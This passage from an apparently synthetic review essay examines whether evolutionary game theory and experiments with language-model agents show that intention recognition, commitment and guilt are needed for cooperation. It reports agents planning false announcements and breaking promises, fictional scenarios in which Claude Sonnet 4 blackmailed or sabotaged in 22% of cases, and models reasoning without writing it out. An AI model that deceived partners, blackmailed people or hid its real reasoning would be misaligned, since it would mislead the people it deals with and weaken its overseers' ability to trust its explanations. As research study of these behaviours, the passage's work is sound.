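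The calculation uses what Jones believed or should have believed, so if he had no idea that Black existed, his degree of blame is close to 1. But a poisoner who did know about Black would get almost no blame for a murder he wanted and carried out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this acceptable because nobody could be quite certain of such a backup plan. They compare the case to voting for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. I find the comparison unconvincing because the poisoner has a victim, while the voter does nothing wrong by voting.

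The same difficulty arises in groups, even without a hidden plotter. Suppose ten fishermen all overfish and the stock collapses. Each reasonably believed that so many others would overfish that his own restraint had only a 5 per cent chance of preventing the collapse. Each then has a degree of blame of 0.05, which adds up to 0.5 for the ten, although together they could certainly have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call such results "somewhat disconcerting". The group has a degree of blame close to 1 if it is treated as a single agent, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this among its members.

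They suggest building on an earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern, in which a person's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have had to act differently for that person's choice to be decisive. In a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five others would have had to change sides, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Unlike the degree of blame, responsibility under this measure never falls to zero for someone who contributed to the result.

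### Learning from the choice not made

The fishermen could also use counterfactuals to decide what to do next season. Pereira and Santos (2019), in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, model a population that learns this way. An agent can compare what it earned with what it would have earned from the other choice if everyone else had still acted as they did, instead of copying someone more successful.

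In an example stag hunt with two players, each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and nothing for hunting stag alone. An agent who caught a hare while its partner hunted stag would have got 4 by joining the partner, so it switches to stag. If both hunted hare, each would have got nothing by switching alone, so neither switches. The agent learns to match its partner but cannot lead the pair to the better outcome.

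The main model extends the stag hunt to larger groups as a public goods game that needs at least M contributors. If fewer than M members contribute, the common project produces nothing and the contributions are lost. In the main example, a group has six members, each contribution is 1, the factor F that multiplies the total is 5.5, and M is 3. A member's payoff is then as follows.

| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for not contributing |
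|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.58 |

A member does better by contributing only when exactly two others contribute, because their contribution then saves the project. If more than two others contribute, the member gains about 0.08 by free-riding, and if fewer do, the member wastes 1 by contributing.

An agent that reasons counterfactually changes its action with probability

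1 / (1 + exp(−β × (payoff the other action would have earned − payoff earned))).

This is the copying rule from the first section, with the role model's payoff replaced by the payoff the agent itself would have had. Both payoffs are averages over all the groups the agent might have joined. Pereira and Santos set β, the influence of payoffs on the decision, to 5 and let agents switch at random 1 per cent of the time.

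In their population of 50, if 20 of an agent's 49 potential partners contribute, the published formulas imply that the agent would gain about 0.3 on average by contributing too, so a non-contributor switches with a probability of 0.82. If only five contribute, the agent would lose about 0.8 by contributing, and the probability falls to 0.02.

### How many contributors does it take?

With either way of learning, contributions tend to die out when they are rare and to spread once enough agents contribute. In a population of 50, the threshold calculated from the formulas is 17 contributors for copiers and 12 for counterfactual reasoners. Above its threshold, each population tends towards a mixture with about 34 contributors. Pereira and Santos report that populations of copiers spend most of their time with few contributors, whereas populations of counterfactual reasoners spend most of theirs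 in the cooperative mixture.

Part of the difference comes from a flaw in copying that a counterfactual comparison removes. Contributors do slightly worse than non-contributors simply because a contributor cannot be its own partner. Someone who compares the two groups' payoffs counts this gap against contributing, even though it doesn't show what would happen if a non-contributor switched.

The rest comes from mistakes. If agents always chose the better action, counterfactual reasoners would need 15 contributors instead of 12. At β = 5, some start contributing even though it isn't yet the better action, which helps the population reach the required number. Copiers make mistakes too, but they can only copy a contributor if they meet one, while counterfactual reasoners can start contributing when nobody else does.

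Pereira and Santos also studied agents who sometimes copy and sometimes reason counterfactually. They report that "a tiny prevalence" of counterfactual reasoning can lead a whole population of copiers to high levels of cooperation. With the values of the main example, including a minimum of three contributors, their equations suggest that the share must be larger, though still a minority. Agents must reason counterfactually in about 30 per cent of their revisions before the population spends half its time in the cooperative mixture. At 10 per cent, the population spends more than 99 per cent of its time with hardly anyone contributing.

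This matters for one application that Pereira and Santos propose, in which a few artificial agents that reason counterfactually would help a human population cooperate. They note that this needs a model with two separate populations, because in their model any agent may use either method. In a real mixed group, the machines might contribute while the humans kept copying the most successful free-riders.

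### Why coordination matters

Without a required minimum number of contributors, the game becomes an ordinary public goods game. Whatever the others do, each contribution of 1 returns only 5.5/6, or about 0.92, to the contributor. An agent that compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned always finds that not contributing is better. The same is true of the donation game. Pereira and Santos therefore expect counterfactual reasoning to make little difference in such games, and report that both ways of learning lead to general defection.

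The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how often agents make mistakes. In the public goods game with F = 5.5 and β = 5, the loss from contributing is so small that a counterfactual reasoner contributes with probability 0.4. The equations therefore give about 40 per cent contributors, compared with about 2 per cent among copiers. With F = 3, the loss is 0.5 and the share falls to about 8 per cent. The agents at F = 5.5 contribute because they are nearly indifferent and choose almost at random, so the result is not evidence that counterfactual reasoning solves the dilemma.

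The model also assumes that agents know what they would have earned if they had acted differently, which Pereira and Santos call a strong assumption. In a two-player game, agents could look this up in the payoff table, but a fisherman would have to estimate how the stock would have responded to a smaller catch. Pereira and Santos represent errors in this estimate only through β. Systematic errors could matter more, because if all agents underestimated the effect of their own restraint, they might never reach the required number of contributors.

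### Moral reasoning or better learning?

Pereira and Santos describe the reasoning in their model as "egotistic". The agent considers only its own payoff, and the same counterfactual reasoning leads it to join a promising project or abandon a struggling one. For example, a contributor in a group with only two contributors got −1, would have got 0 by keeping its money, and so is likely to stop. In a group with four contributors, it would have gained a little by free-riding. Contributing spreads only because enough agents are in groups that need one more contributor.

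The lecture slides *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (Pereira, 2021) compare counterfactual learning to debugging a program or choosing the best response in game theory. Both comparisons suggest a way to learn better rather than a form of moral reasoning. A burglar could learn in the same way, without reasoning morally, by working out that he would have escaped through the back door.

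The trolley programs are closer to moral reasoning than the stag hunt agents are. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the philosopher James Moor's category of explicit ethical agents, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning in their decisions. A reader can therefore find moral premises in their programming. A program that forbids using harm as a means fits this description. The stag hunt agents do not, because their update rule contains only payoffs. But the programmer supplies the moral premise in the trolley programs by deciding which effects count as harm and which goal counts as good. The program then uses counterfactual reasoning to determine how the harm and the goal are connected.

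Pereira and colleagues make a stronger claim for counterfactual reasoning, which they say makes moral autonomy possible when agents use it to learn from a shared history. The agent considers what it would have done differently had it known what it knows now. Neither kind of model quite does this, since only the trolley programs judge acts and only the stag hunters learn from them.

In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest connecting moral judgement and learning through compound counterfactuals, such as "Had I known then what I know now, would acting differently have led to something better?" This question could help distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. For example, a doctor whose patient died from a drug's unknown side effect can conclude that another drug would have been better and prescribe it next time, without accepting blame for the first choice.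 A doctor who failed to read a warning about the side effect should also prescribe the other drug next time, but cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

The population model would also need agents that care about the result for others. Pereira and Santos mention, but do not model, a more sophisticated agent that would look for a way to improve its own payoff without making its partner worse off. Even that agent would not contribute in the ordinary public goods game, where contributing always lowers its own payoff. An agent that gave the others' payoffs some weight could contribute. With F = 5.5 and six players, contributing lowers its own payoff by about 0.08 and raises the other five players' payoffs by about 4.6 in total, so it would contribute if it valued a gain to others at even a fiftieth of an equal gain to itself.

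## Do agents built on language models show these capacities?

In the evolutionary models, researchers build these capacities into the agents. A large language model has no preprogrammed strategy for a game. It learns to predict text written by people, who promise, apologise and bear grudges, and is then trained further to follow instructions. Researchers have it play by describing a game in a prompt, adding what happened in earlier rounds, and asking for a move. They can then see whether reciprocity, promise-keeping or guilt appears without being programmed, and whether prompts or training make it stronger.

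Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found behaviour of all these kinds, but it varied greatly with the model, the game and the wording. One model kept every promise in one game and broke most of them in another. The experiments also involve no selection. A model's payoffs are usually just numbers in a prompt and don't determine whether anyone copies it, so the results show which habits the model learned in training rather than which strategies would spread.

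### Cooperation in a moral setting

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models cooperate more when a game has an obvious moral side. Nine models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games against a partner who always cooperated or always defected. Each game had a neutral version and three moral ones. The prompts did not give the models a goal.

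In one moral version, the model runs one of two competing technology companies and decides every month whether to train its product on data that violates users' privacy. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If 100 new users are available and both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, privacy watchdogs notice and each company gets 30.

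The table gives the results for six of the models. In the public goods games, the cooperation rate is the share the model contributed of its money. The last column shows how closely the model's move matched its partner's previous move.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Match with partner, moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% |
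| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, so describing what is at stake can produce cooperation that the payoffs alone do not. Backmann and colleagues count cooperation as the moral choice whatever the partner does. By that measure, a tit-for-tat player would score only a little above 50 per cent, because half its partners always defect.

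The last column is more informative about social capacities. An agent that ignored its partner would get 50 per cent, since it would match one type of partner as often as it failed to match the other. GPT-4o-mini cooperated a lot, but its figure is close to 50 per cent, so it hardly responded to how its partner behaved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated less but responded much more. In the evolutionary models, unconditional cooperators let defectors spread, so Claude's behaviour would probably be better for a group despite its lower score.

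Most models cooperated most when they played business partners who had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. Respect for the commitment could explain this, but so could the friendlier relationship, because the players in the other two moral versions were competitors. All the models cooperated less when low earnings could eliminate them from the game.

### Does more reasoning help?

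Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary language models in a public goods game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so with all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

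Agents also chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one. Each agent would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and nobody used sanctions, or with 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

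| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

People in the experiment the game is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The five reasoning models in the last rows all contributed less than the two ordinary models above them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

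The second half of that conclusion is less well supported. The o1 models differ from GPT-4o and Llama in much besides reasoning. The three o3-mini rows differ only in the amount of reasoning. As it increases, the average contribution rises but the payoff falls, probably because agents that reasoned more also relied more on punishment. At the highest setting, they earned less than they would have if everyone had contributed nothing and used no sanctions.

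The results of Backmann and colleagues are mixed too. Their two least cooperative models were reasoning models, but the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated more in the moral versions than two ordinary models did. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current reasoning model would free-ride. But they show that an agent can get better at working out its options without becoming more cooperative, which was also true of the agents that recognise intentions.

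### "What if everybody does this?"

In the stag hunt model of Pereira and Santos, agents asked what they would have earned by acting differently while everyone else acted as before. The model leaves out another form of counterfactual reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everyone acted as it is about to. Philosophers call this universalisation.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose five fishermen can each catch up to five fish, and the lake collapses if they catch more than 15 in total. If the other four take two each, the fifth can take five without causing a collapse, so the answer to the first question is to take five. If everyone took five, the total would be 25 and nobody would get anything, so the answer to the second is to take at most three.

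*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation for studying how language-model agents manage shared resources. Five copies of a model decide each month how much to harvest, and they succeed if they don't exhaust the resource. Only the largest and most powerful models of the time ever succeeded, and even the best one did so in fewer than 54 per cent of its runs. Communication between the agents was essential to success.

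One explanation is that the agents fail to foresee the long-term effects of their harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the proposed remedy, an extra sentence in the prompt stating that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. The simulation calculates this amount and inserts it into the sentence.

The agents therefore don't have to do the universalising themselves, because the prompt includes both the question and its answer, given as a number. If agents then harvest less, they may be responding sensibly to information about consequences, which is useful but easier than thinking of the question. They may also be treating the number as a recommended limit. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving some agents the same number without the words about everyone, and asking others "What if everybody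 does this?" without giving a number.

### Do agents keep their promises?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games, including the fishing game above. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice, which would stay private. On average, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B, the most reliable model, to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, the least reliable.

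These rates probably overstate how readily the models break promises, because the researchers had assigned the promises and the prompt told the models to maximise their own payout. Even so, the models broke promises less often when they would gain at the group's expense (38 per cent of the time) than when they could gain without harming the group (73 per cent).

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. Each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the other players, and it saw these ratings when planning the next round.

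How often an agent kept its promises depended mostly on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in Weakest Link but 62 per cent in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for everyone. Llama 4 Maverick broke 10 per cent in the fishing game and 99 per cent in a game where players decide whether to visit a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full.

Claude's perfect record came in Weakest Link, a game that rewards honesty. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Under the rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a player gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If everyone announces 5 and the others keep their word, a player who does the same gets 5, and one who makes less effort gets at most 4. The game is a stag hunt for larger groups, and a promise in it can be believable without a penalty for breaking it. GPT-5.2 and Llama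 still broke many promises in the early rounds and became more reliable as the game went on.

In the Diner's Dilemma, a player does gain by breaking a promise. Five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. GPT-5.2 broke its promises 97 per cent of the time by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one.

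Llama broke its promises nearly as often in this game, but in the other direction. It announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so a group of five Llama agents earned almost the maximum. We therefore can't tell from the number of broken promises whether anyone was worse off.

Conversely, agents also learned to be honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90 per cent of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would defect by ordering the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their payoff stayed at 2. Unlike the agreements in the models of commitment, these announcements carried no penalty.

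Trusting agents did badly in mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents had an average payoff of 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds while the others kept ordering the expensive one. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while the others did not take Llama's seriously. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which suggests that information about others' intentions helps only an agent that can judge how far to believe it.

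### Did the agents mean to deceive?

In the games with the most broken promises, agents had already written more than 90 per cent of the breaches into their private plans. An agent might plan to announce the cheap dish to gain trust and then order the expensive one. This looks like deliberate deception, but the planning prompt may have suggested that an agent's words and actions could differ, because it asked about them separately. It also told the agent to maximise its own outcome.

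In the one-round games, most of the explanations models gave for breaking a promise did not acknowledge that they were breaking it, according to another language model that scored more than 20,000 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that models usually break promises because they pursue payoffs without reflecting, not because they mean to deceive. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model might have been aware of the promise without mentioning it.

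An agent can also make a promise that it has no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that fail because of the agent's setup. A chatbot might promise to check on a user tomorrow, although nothing will start it again then. The models of commitment omit this problem because every agent in them can always do what it has agreed to do. A reliable memory and a timer would help here, but a penalty or a good character would not.

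### Saying sorry and doing better

A model that writes "I feel guilty" may only be continuing a conversation as people usually would. Functional guilt requires a state that arises from the agent's own wrongdoing and changes what it does next. Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment on apologies allows a partial test, because they recorded whether each model cooperated after apologising for what it had supposedly done in the previous round.

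For two of the four models, there were enough cases with and without an apology to compare.

| Model | Previous round | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | It exploited its partner | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both defected | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both defected | 49% | 94% |

Claude's apologies for its own defection were a moderately good sign that cooperation would follow, but Mistral's apologies after mutual defection were a bad sign. The models often said they were apologising to repair trust. When an agent gave this reason after exploiting its partner, Claude and its partner both cooperated 74 per cent of the time, but the two Mistral agents did so only 23 per cent of the time. Confusion about labels may explain some of the inconsistency, since the prompt called defection "Option A" and a few of Claude's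 messages described Option A as cooperation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved much more like the reforming defectors in the guilt models. They apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. After exploiting their partner, they cooperated in 96 and 99 per cent of cases respectively. When compensation was possible, GPT-5.5 offered it in 29 of 30 such cases. After mutual defection, neither model offered compensation, but both still cooperated almost every time. Because they nearly always apologised for defecting, the experiment can't show whether they would have cooperated as often without an apology.

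The results also show the difference between social and non-social guilt, although the researchers did not set out to test it. In one condition, the prompt also described an earlier round, including who had apologised for it. When Claude had exploited its partner, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both had apologised for the earlier round, but only 23 per cent if Claude alone had. Claude had apologised in both cases, so the difference comes from the partner's apology. Like an agent with social guilt, Claude was more willing to show remorse to a partner who had shown some. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections whatever the partner had done, as an agent with non-social guilt would.

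The researchers asked the language models for the apology and the next move in separate prompts, and the second prompt described everything relevant again. The models therefore carried no feeling from one decision to the next. Any connection between the two was in the text, which served the same function as the counter in the guilt models. A functionalist might accept this as a kind of memory for guilt, but the experimenters wrote the transcript and could have changed its record of the agent's past.

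Repairing cooperation also requires forgiveness. According to *When Agents Lie*, Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 defected permanently in a repeated game after the other player defected once, as a grim-trigger player does. GPT-5.5 seems more forgiving. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, the exploited partner cooperated 66 per cent of the time after GPT-5.5 apologised, compared with 46 per cent for Gemini. The two experiments differ too much to show how far forgiveness has improved, particularly because GPT-4 received no apology.

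### Emotions inside the model

Researchers can look for guilt in a model's internal activity as well as in its behaviour. They can train a simple detector to find a pattern that accompanies a given emotion, then strengthen the pattern to test whether it affects the output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that such an effect wouldn't make the emotion the model's own. A model needs some representation of fear to write about a frightened character, and strengthening that representation could change the text without the model being afraid.

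A model that can finish a story about a remorseful thief must represent remorse in some way, but this doesn't show that the model has guilt of its own. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, evidence of a model's own emotion would be a structure that tracks what has happened to the system itself and what depends on it, beyond what the model has learned about human emotions from text. For guilt, that would mean a state that responds to the agent's own defections and not to those it reads about. If researchers then suppressed that state and the agent stopped making amends, they would have good evidence of guilt in the functional sense. A confession alone would add little evidence, because a model can also write one for a character.

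### General capacity or narrow habit?

Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained language-model agents in social dilemmas with rewards based on different moral theories, including utilitarianism and duty-based ethics. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that what the agents learned carried over to similar games, but argues that these games were too much like the training games to show that the agents had learned anything general. It also argues that the method rewards choices regardless of the reasoning behind them.

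The choice of reward affects how easily a trained agent can be exploited. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, suppose the reward is the total payoff of both players. Cooperation raises this total by 1 whatever the partner does, so a well-trained agent will cooperate even with a partner who always defects. Backmann and colleagues, discussing the work of Tennant and others, note that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier to exploit.

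*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at the AI company Anthropic, compared training on the right actions with training on the reasons for them. It used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material.

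- **Refusals in similar scenarios:** about 10,000 examples reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.
- **Refusals with ethical reasons:** examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.
- **Advice to people facing a dilemma:** these examples achieved the same improvement as the larger set with one twenty-eighth as much text.

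The last result is the best evidence that training can produce something more general than a habit. In the advice examples, the model only advised users about their dilemmas, yet it behaved better when it had to act in a dilemma itself. It also did better than the other copies on a separate, broader test of misbehaviour. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than without any training.

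Other results in the study suggest that good behaviour learned in one setting may not carry over to others. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on playing the character called Claude. Training on scenarios like those in the test could also improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, an agent trained on prisoner's dilemmas might learn to choose "cooperate" whenever it recognises the game, but still take too many fish from a shared lake.

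*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, is more cautious. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice examples may therefore be an exception. The tests also involved a single model facing temptation, so it is unknown whether a model trained on these examples would keep its promises to other agents or forgive a partner's mistake.

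Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to tell a general capacity from a habit. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability could give an admirable explanation that had little to do with its choice, or choose well for reasons it never wrote down. Its behaviour in games unlike those it trained on would be better evidence of a general capacity, especially when keeping a promise puts it at a disadvantage.

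## Do the results show that the capacities are necessary?

A machine that behaved well in groups without any of the four capacities would refute the functional reading of "necessary". The evolutionary models cannot rule out such a machine, and other research on cooperation contains several candidates.

### Helpful or necessary?

The models compare a population that has a capacity with one that lacks it. In the commitment model, for example, proposers keep the population cooperating most of the time, whereas without agreements almost everyone defects. This shows that agreements help against four particular rivals. To prove that agreements are necessary, a modeller would have to show that no agent without them does as well in the same situation. Since a repeated game allows infinitely many strategies, favourable comparisons can never establish this.

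The choice of rivals also matters for the weaker claim. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) complain that researchers usually test a new strategy against a few hand-picked opponents. They drew the entrants for thousands of tournaments at random from a library of 195 strategies. No strategy did well in every type of tournament, and earlier tournament winners such as tit-for-tat were no longer among the best.

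In his review, Han lists kinship, group ties, reciprocity and networks among other sources of cooperation, and presents the work on cognition and emotion as an addition to them. His position is more cautious than that of Pereira and colleagues, who call the capacities necessary in their 2021 survey.

### Five routes to cooperation

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a simple condition for each of five ways natural selection can favour cooperators. The third column of the table applies these conditions to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

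| Route | Condition | With b = 2 and c = 1 | What a cooperator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness > c/b | Closer relatives than full siblings | Help relatives |
| Direct reciprocity | chance of another round > c/b | More than two rounds on average | Remember the partner's last move |
| Indirect reciprocity | chance of knowing a person's reputation > c/b | Known reputations for more than half of all partners | Learn and remember reputations |
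| Networks | b/c > average number of neighbours | Fewer than two neighbours | Help every neighbour |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + (maximum group size / number of groups) | Groups smaller than the number of groups | Help the whole group |

These are minimum conditions, and Nowak gives stricter ones for the two kinds of reciprocity. At these payoffs, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over defection only if games last more than three rounds on average. A single tit-for-tat player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors only if games last more than four rounds on average.

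None of the five conditions involves intentions, promises or guilt. The cooperators in Nowak's network model help all their neighbours regardless of how those neighbours behave, and they survive because they cluster. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers how the same five mechanisms might operate in tumours, whose cells have no minds.

However, the capacities could operate within these routes rather than compete with them. *Human cooperation* (2013) defines a mechanism of this kind as an "interaction structure", which specifies how individuals meet, earn payoffs and compete, but not how they decide what to do. Two people who meet repeatedly could sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, or by reading each other's intentions and feeling guilty about their lapses. The necessity claim fails if copying is good enough.

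Indirect reciprocity comes closest to supporting the claim, because Nowak writes that it has "substantial cognitive demands". People must keep track of relationships throughout the group, and they need language to gossip about them. He also thinks that indirect reciprocity leads to morality and social norms. If he is right, human morality depended on advanced mental abilities, but the ones he names are memory, social monitoring and language. On the evolutionary reading, guilt or intention recognition must also have been indispensable, and nothing in Nowak's account requires either.

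The rule for assigning reputations can be very simple. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated competing groups and found that natural selection and mutation led to a norm with only four cases. Helping a good person or refusing to help a bad one earns a good reputation, and the opposite choices earn a bad one. An observer applying this norm needs to know what someone did and to whom, but not why. Someone who accidentally fails to help a good person gets a bad reputation, just as a deliberate offender would, and either can regain a good one with the next correct act.

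### A handshake that nobody designed

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found a more surprising counterexample in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*. They tested every pairing of 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 2 to 14 players. Players with higher total payoffs were more likely to reproduce. There were no mutations, so one of the two strategies always took over eventually.

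Knight and colleagues had evolved three of the strategies for this contest. Each was a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state determines its next move, and the partner's reply determines its next state. An evolutionary algorithm varied the machines at random and kept those that most often took over a population after starting as half of it. The training opponents were drawn from 150 strategies, and the process ran for fewer than 50 generations.

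Two of the three machines evolved a handshake, an opening sequence that identifies others of the same kind. The first, TF1, cooperates twice and then defects. If its partner has done the same, both cooperate from then on, unless the partner later defects. The second, TF2, cooperates once and defects twice. Nobody programmed these sequences or rewarded the machines for having them. The table compares the three machines, in populations of 14, with Collective Strategy, which has a human-designed handshake.

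| Strategy | Handshake | Average chance of resisting a single invader | Rank as an invader, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | designed | 99.8% | 23 |
| TF1 | evolved | 99.7% | 46 |
| TF2 | evolved | 99.5% | 30 |
| TF3 | none | 95.9% | 16 |

A strategy with no advantage or disadvantage would resist invasion 92.9 per cent of the time, or 13 times in 14. The best resistors all used a handshake, because it let them cooperate with each other while giving newcomers almost nothing. A handshake is less useful to a lone invader, which has no partner to exchange it with. The best invaders were generally cooperative strategies that never defected first.

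If the handshake counts as intention recognition because each machine uses its partner's first moves to predict the later ones, then tit-for-tat recognises intentions too. The necessity claim would then mean little more than that agents should respond to how their partners behave, and even that would be false for Nowak's cooperators on networks, who respond to nothing. If recognition means something richer, such as weighing evidence about a partner's character, then a machine with 16 states can cooperate without it.

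The handshaking machines are in one respect poor models of good behaviour, since TF2 defects against nearly every strategy except copies of itself and two others with a similar opening. Knight and colleagues suggest a parallel with human in-groups and the costly rituals that hold them together.

### Where the simple routes fail

Handshakes, reputations and clusters all need favourable conditions. The capacities might still be necessary where these conditions are missing: when mistakes are common, in single encounters, among strangers or in large groups.

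Knight and colleagues warn that noise may break a handshake. TF3, the machine that evolved no handshake, was also the only one they trained with noise (1 per cent), although its population size and number of states differed too.

The tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues are a better test. They rank entrants from 0 (first) to 1 (last). In tournaments with up to 10 per cent noise, a strategy called DBS had a median rank of 0, so it won at least half the time. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed DBS to decide whether an unexpected defection is an accident or a real change in the opponent's behaviour, so this is good evidence that distinguishing accidents from intentions helps. But the runner-up, a finite-state machine trained in noise, did almost as well, with a median rank of 0.008, equivalent to second place in a field of 126. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated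 Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports a similar order at 5 per cent noise, with DBS first and trained strategies just behind it.

DBS's lead also depends on the noise level. An earlier version of the analysis, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), included every noise level below 50 per cent, and DBS was not in the top 15. The winner was MEM2, which switches between tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and constant defection.

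Inferring intentions can even sharply reduce cooperation when both players do it. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) compares agents that take every move at face value with agents that know how often moves go wrong and infer what their partner meant to do. Against tit-for-tat, the agents that inferred intentions did better until noise reached 25 per cent, where the two kinds did equally well. When two agents that inferred intentions played each other, they cooperated more than the simpler agents at 5 per cent noise. Between 10 and 15 per cent noise, however, their rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25 per cent, and they earned less than the simpler agents.

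At 15 per cent noise, the agents could still tell accidents from hostility, but much of the hostility was real. Each agent planned five rounds ahead. At 10 per cent noise, it had learned that a cooperating partner would intend to cooperate again with probability 0.907, so good intentions would last all five rounds with probability 0.907⁵, or 0.61. At 15 per cent noise, these probabilities fell to 0.761 and 0.26. Each agent therefore expected its partner to turn hostile and retaliated, which gave the partner a reason to do the same. Mahadew and Shock attribute this collapse of cooperation to the accuracy of the inference.

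Simple rules can also restore cooperation after a mistake. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* presents CAPRI, a strategy whose moves are fully determined by the last three rounds. If a CAPRI player defects by accident, its partner defects once in return while the offender cooperates, and then both cooperate again. According to the paper, CAPRI is robust for any population size and any ratio of benefit to cost. Accepting punishment for one's own mistake looks a little like guilt, but CAPRI has no guilt threshold, and the offender gives up nothing beyond the lost round.

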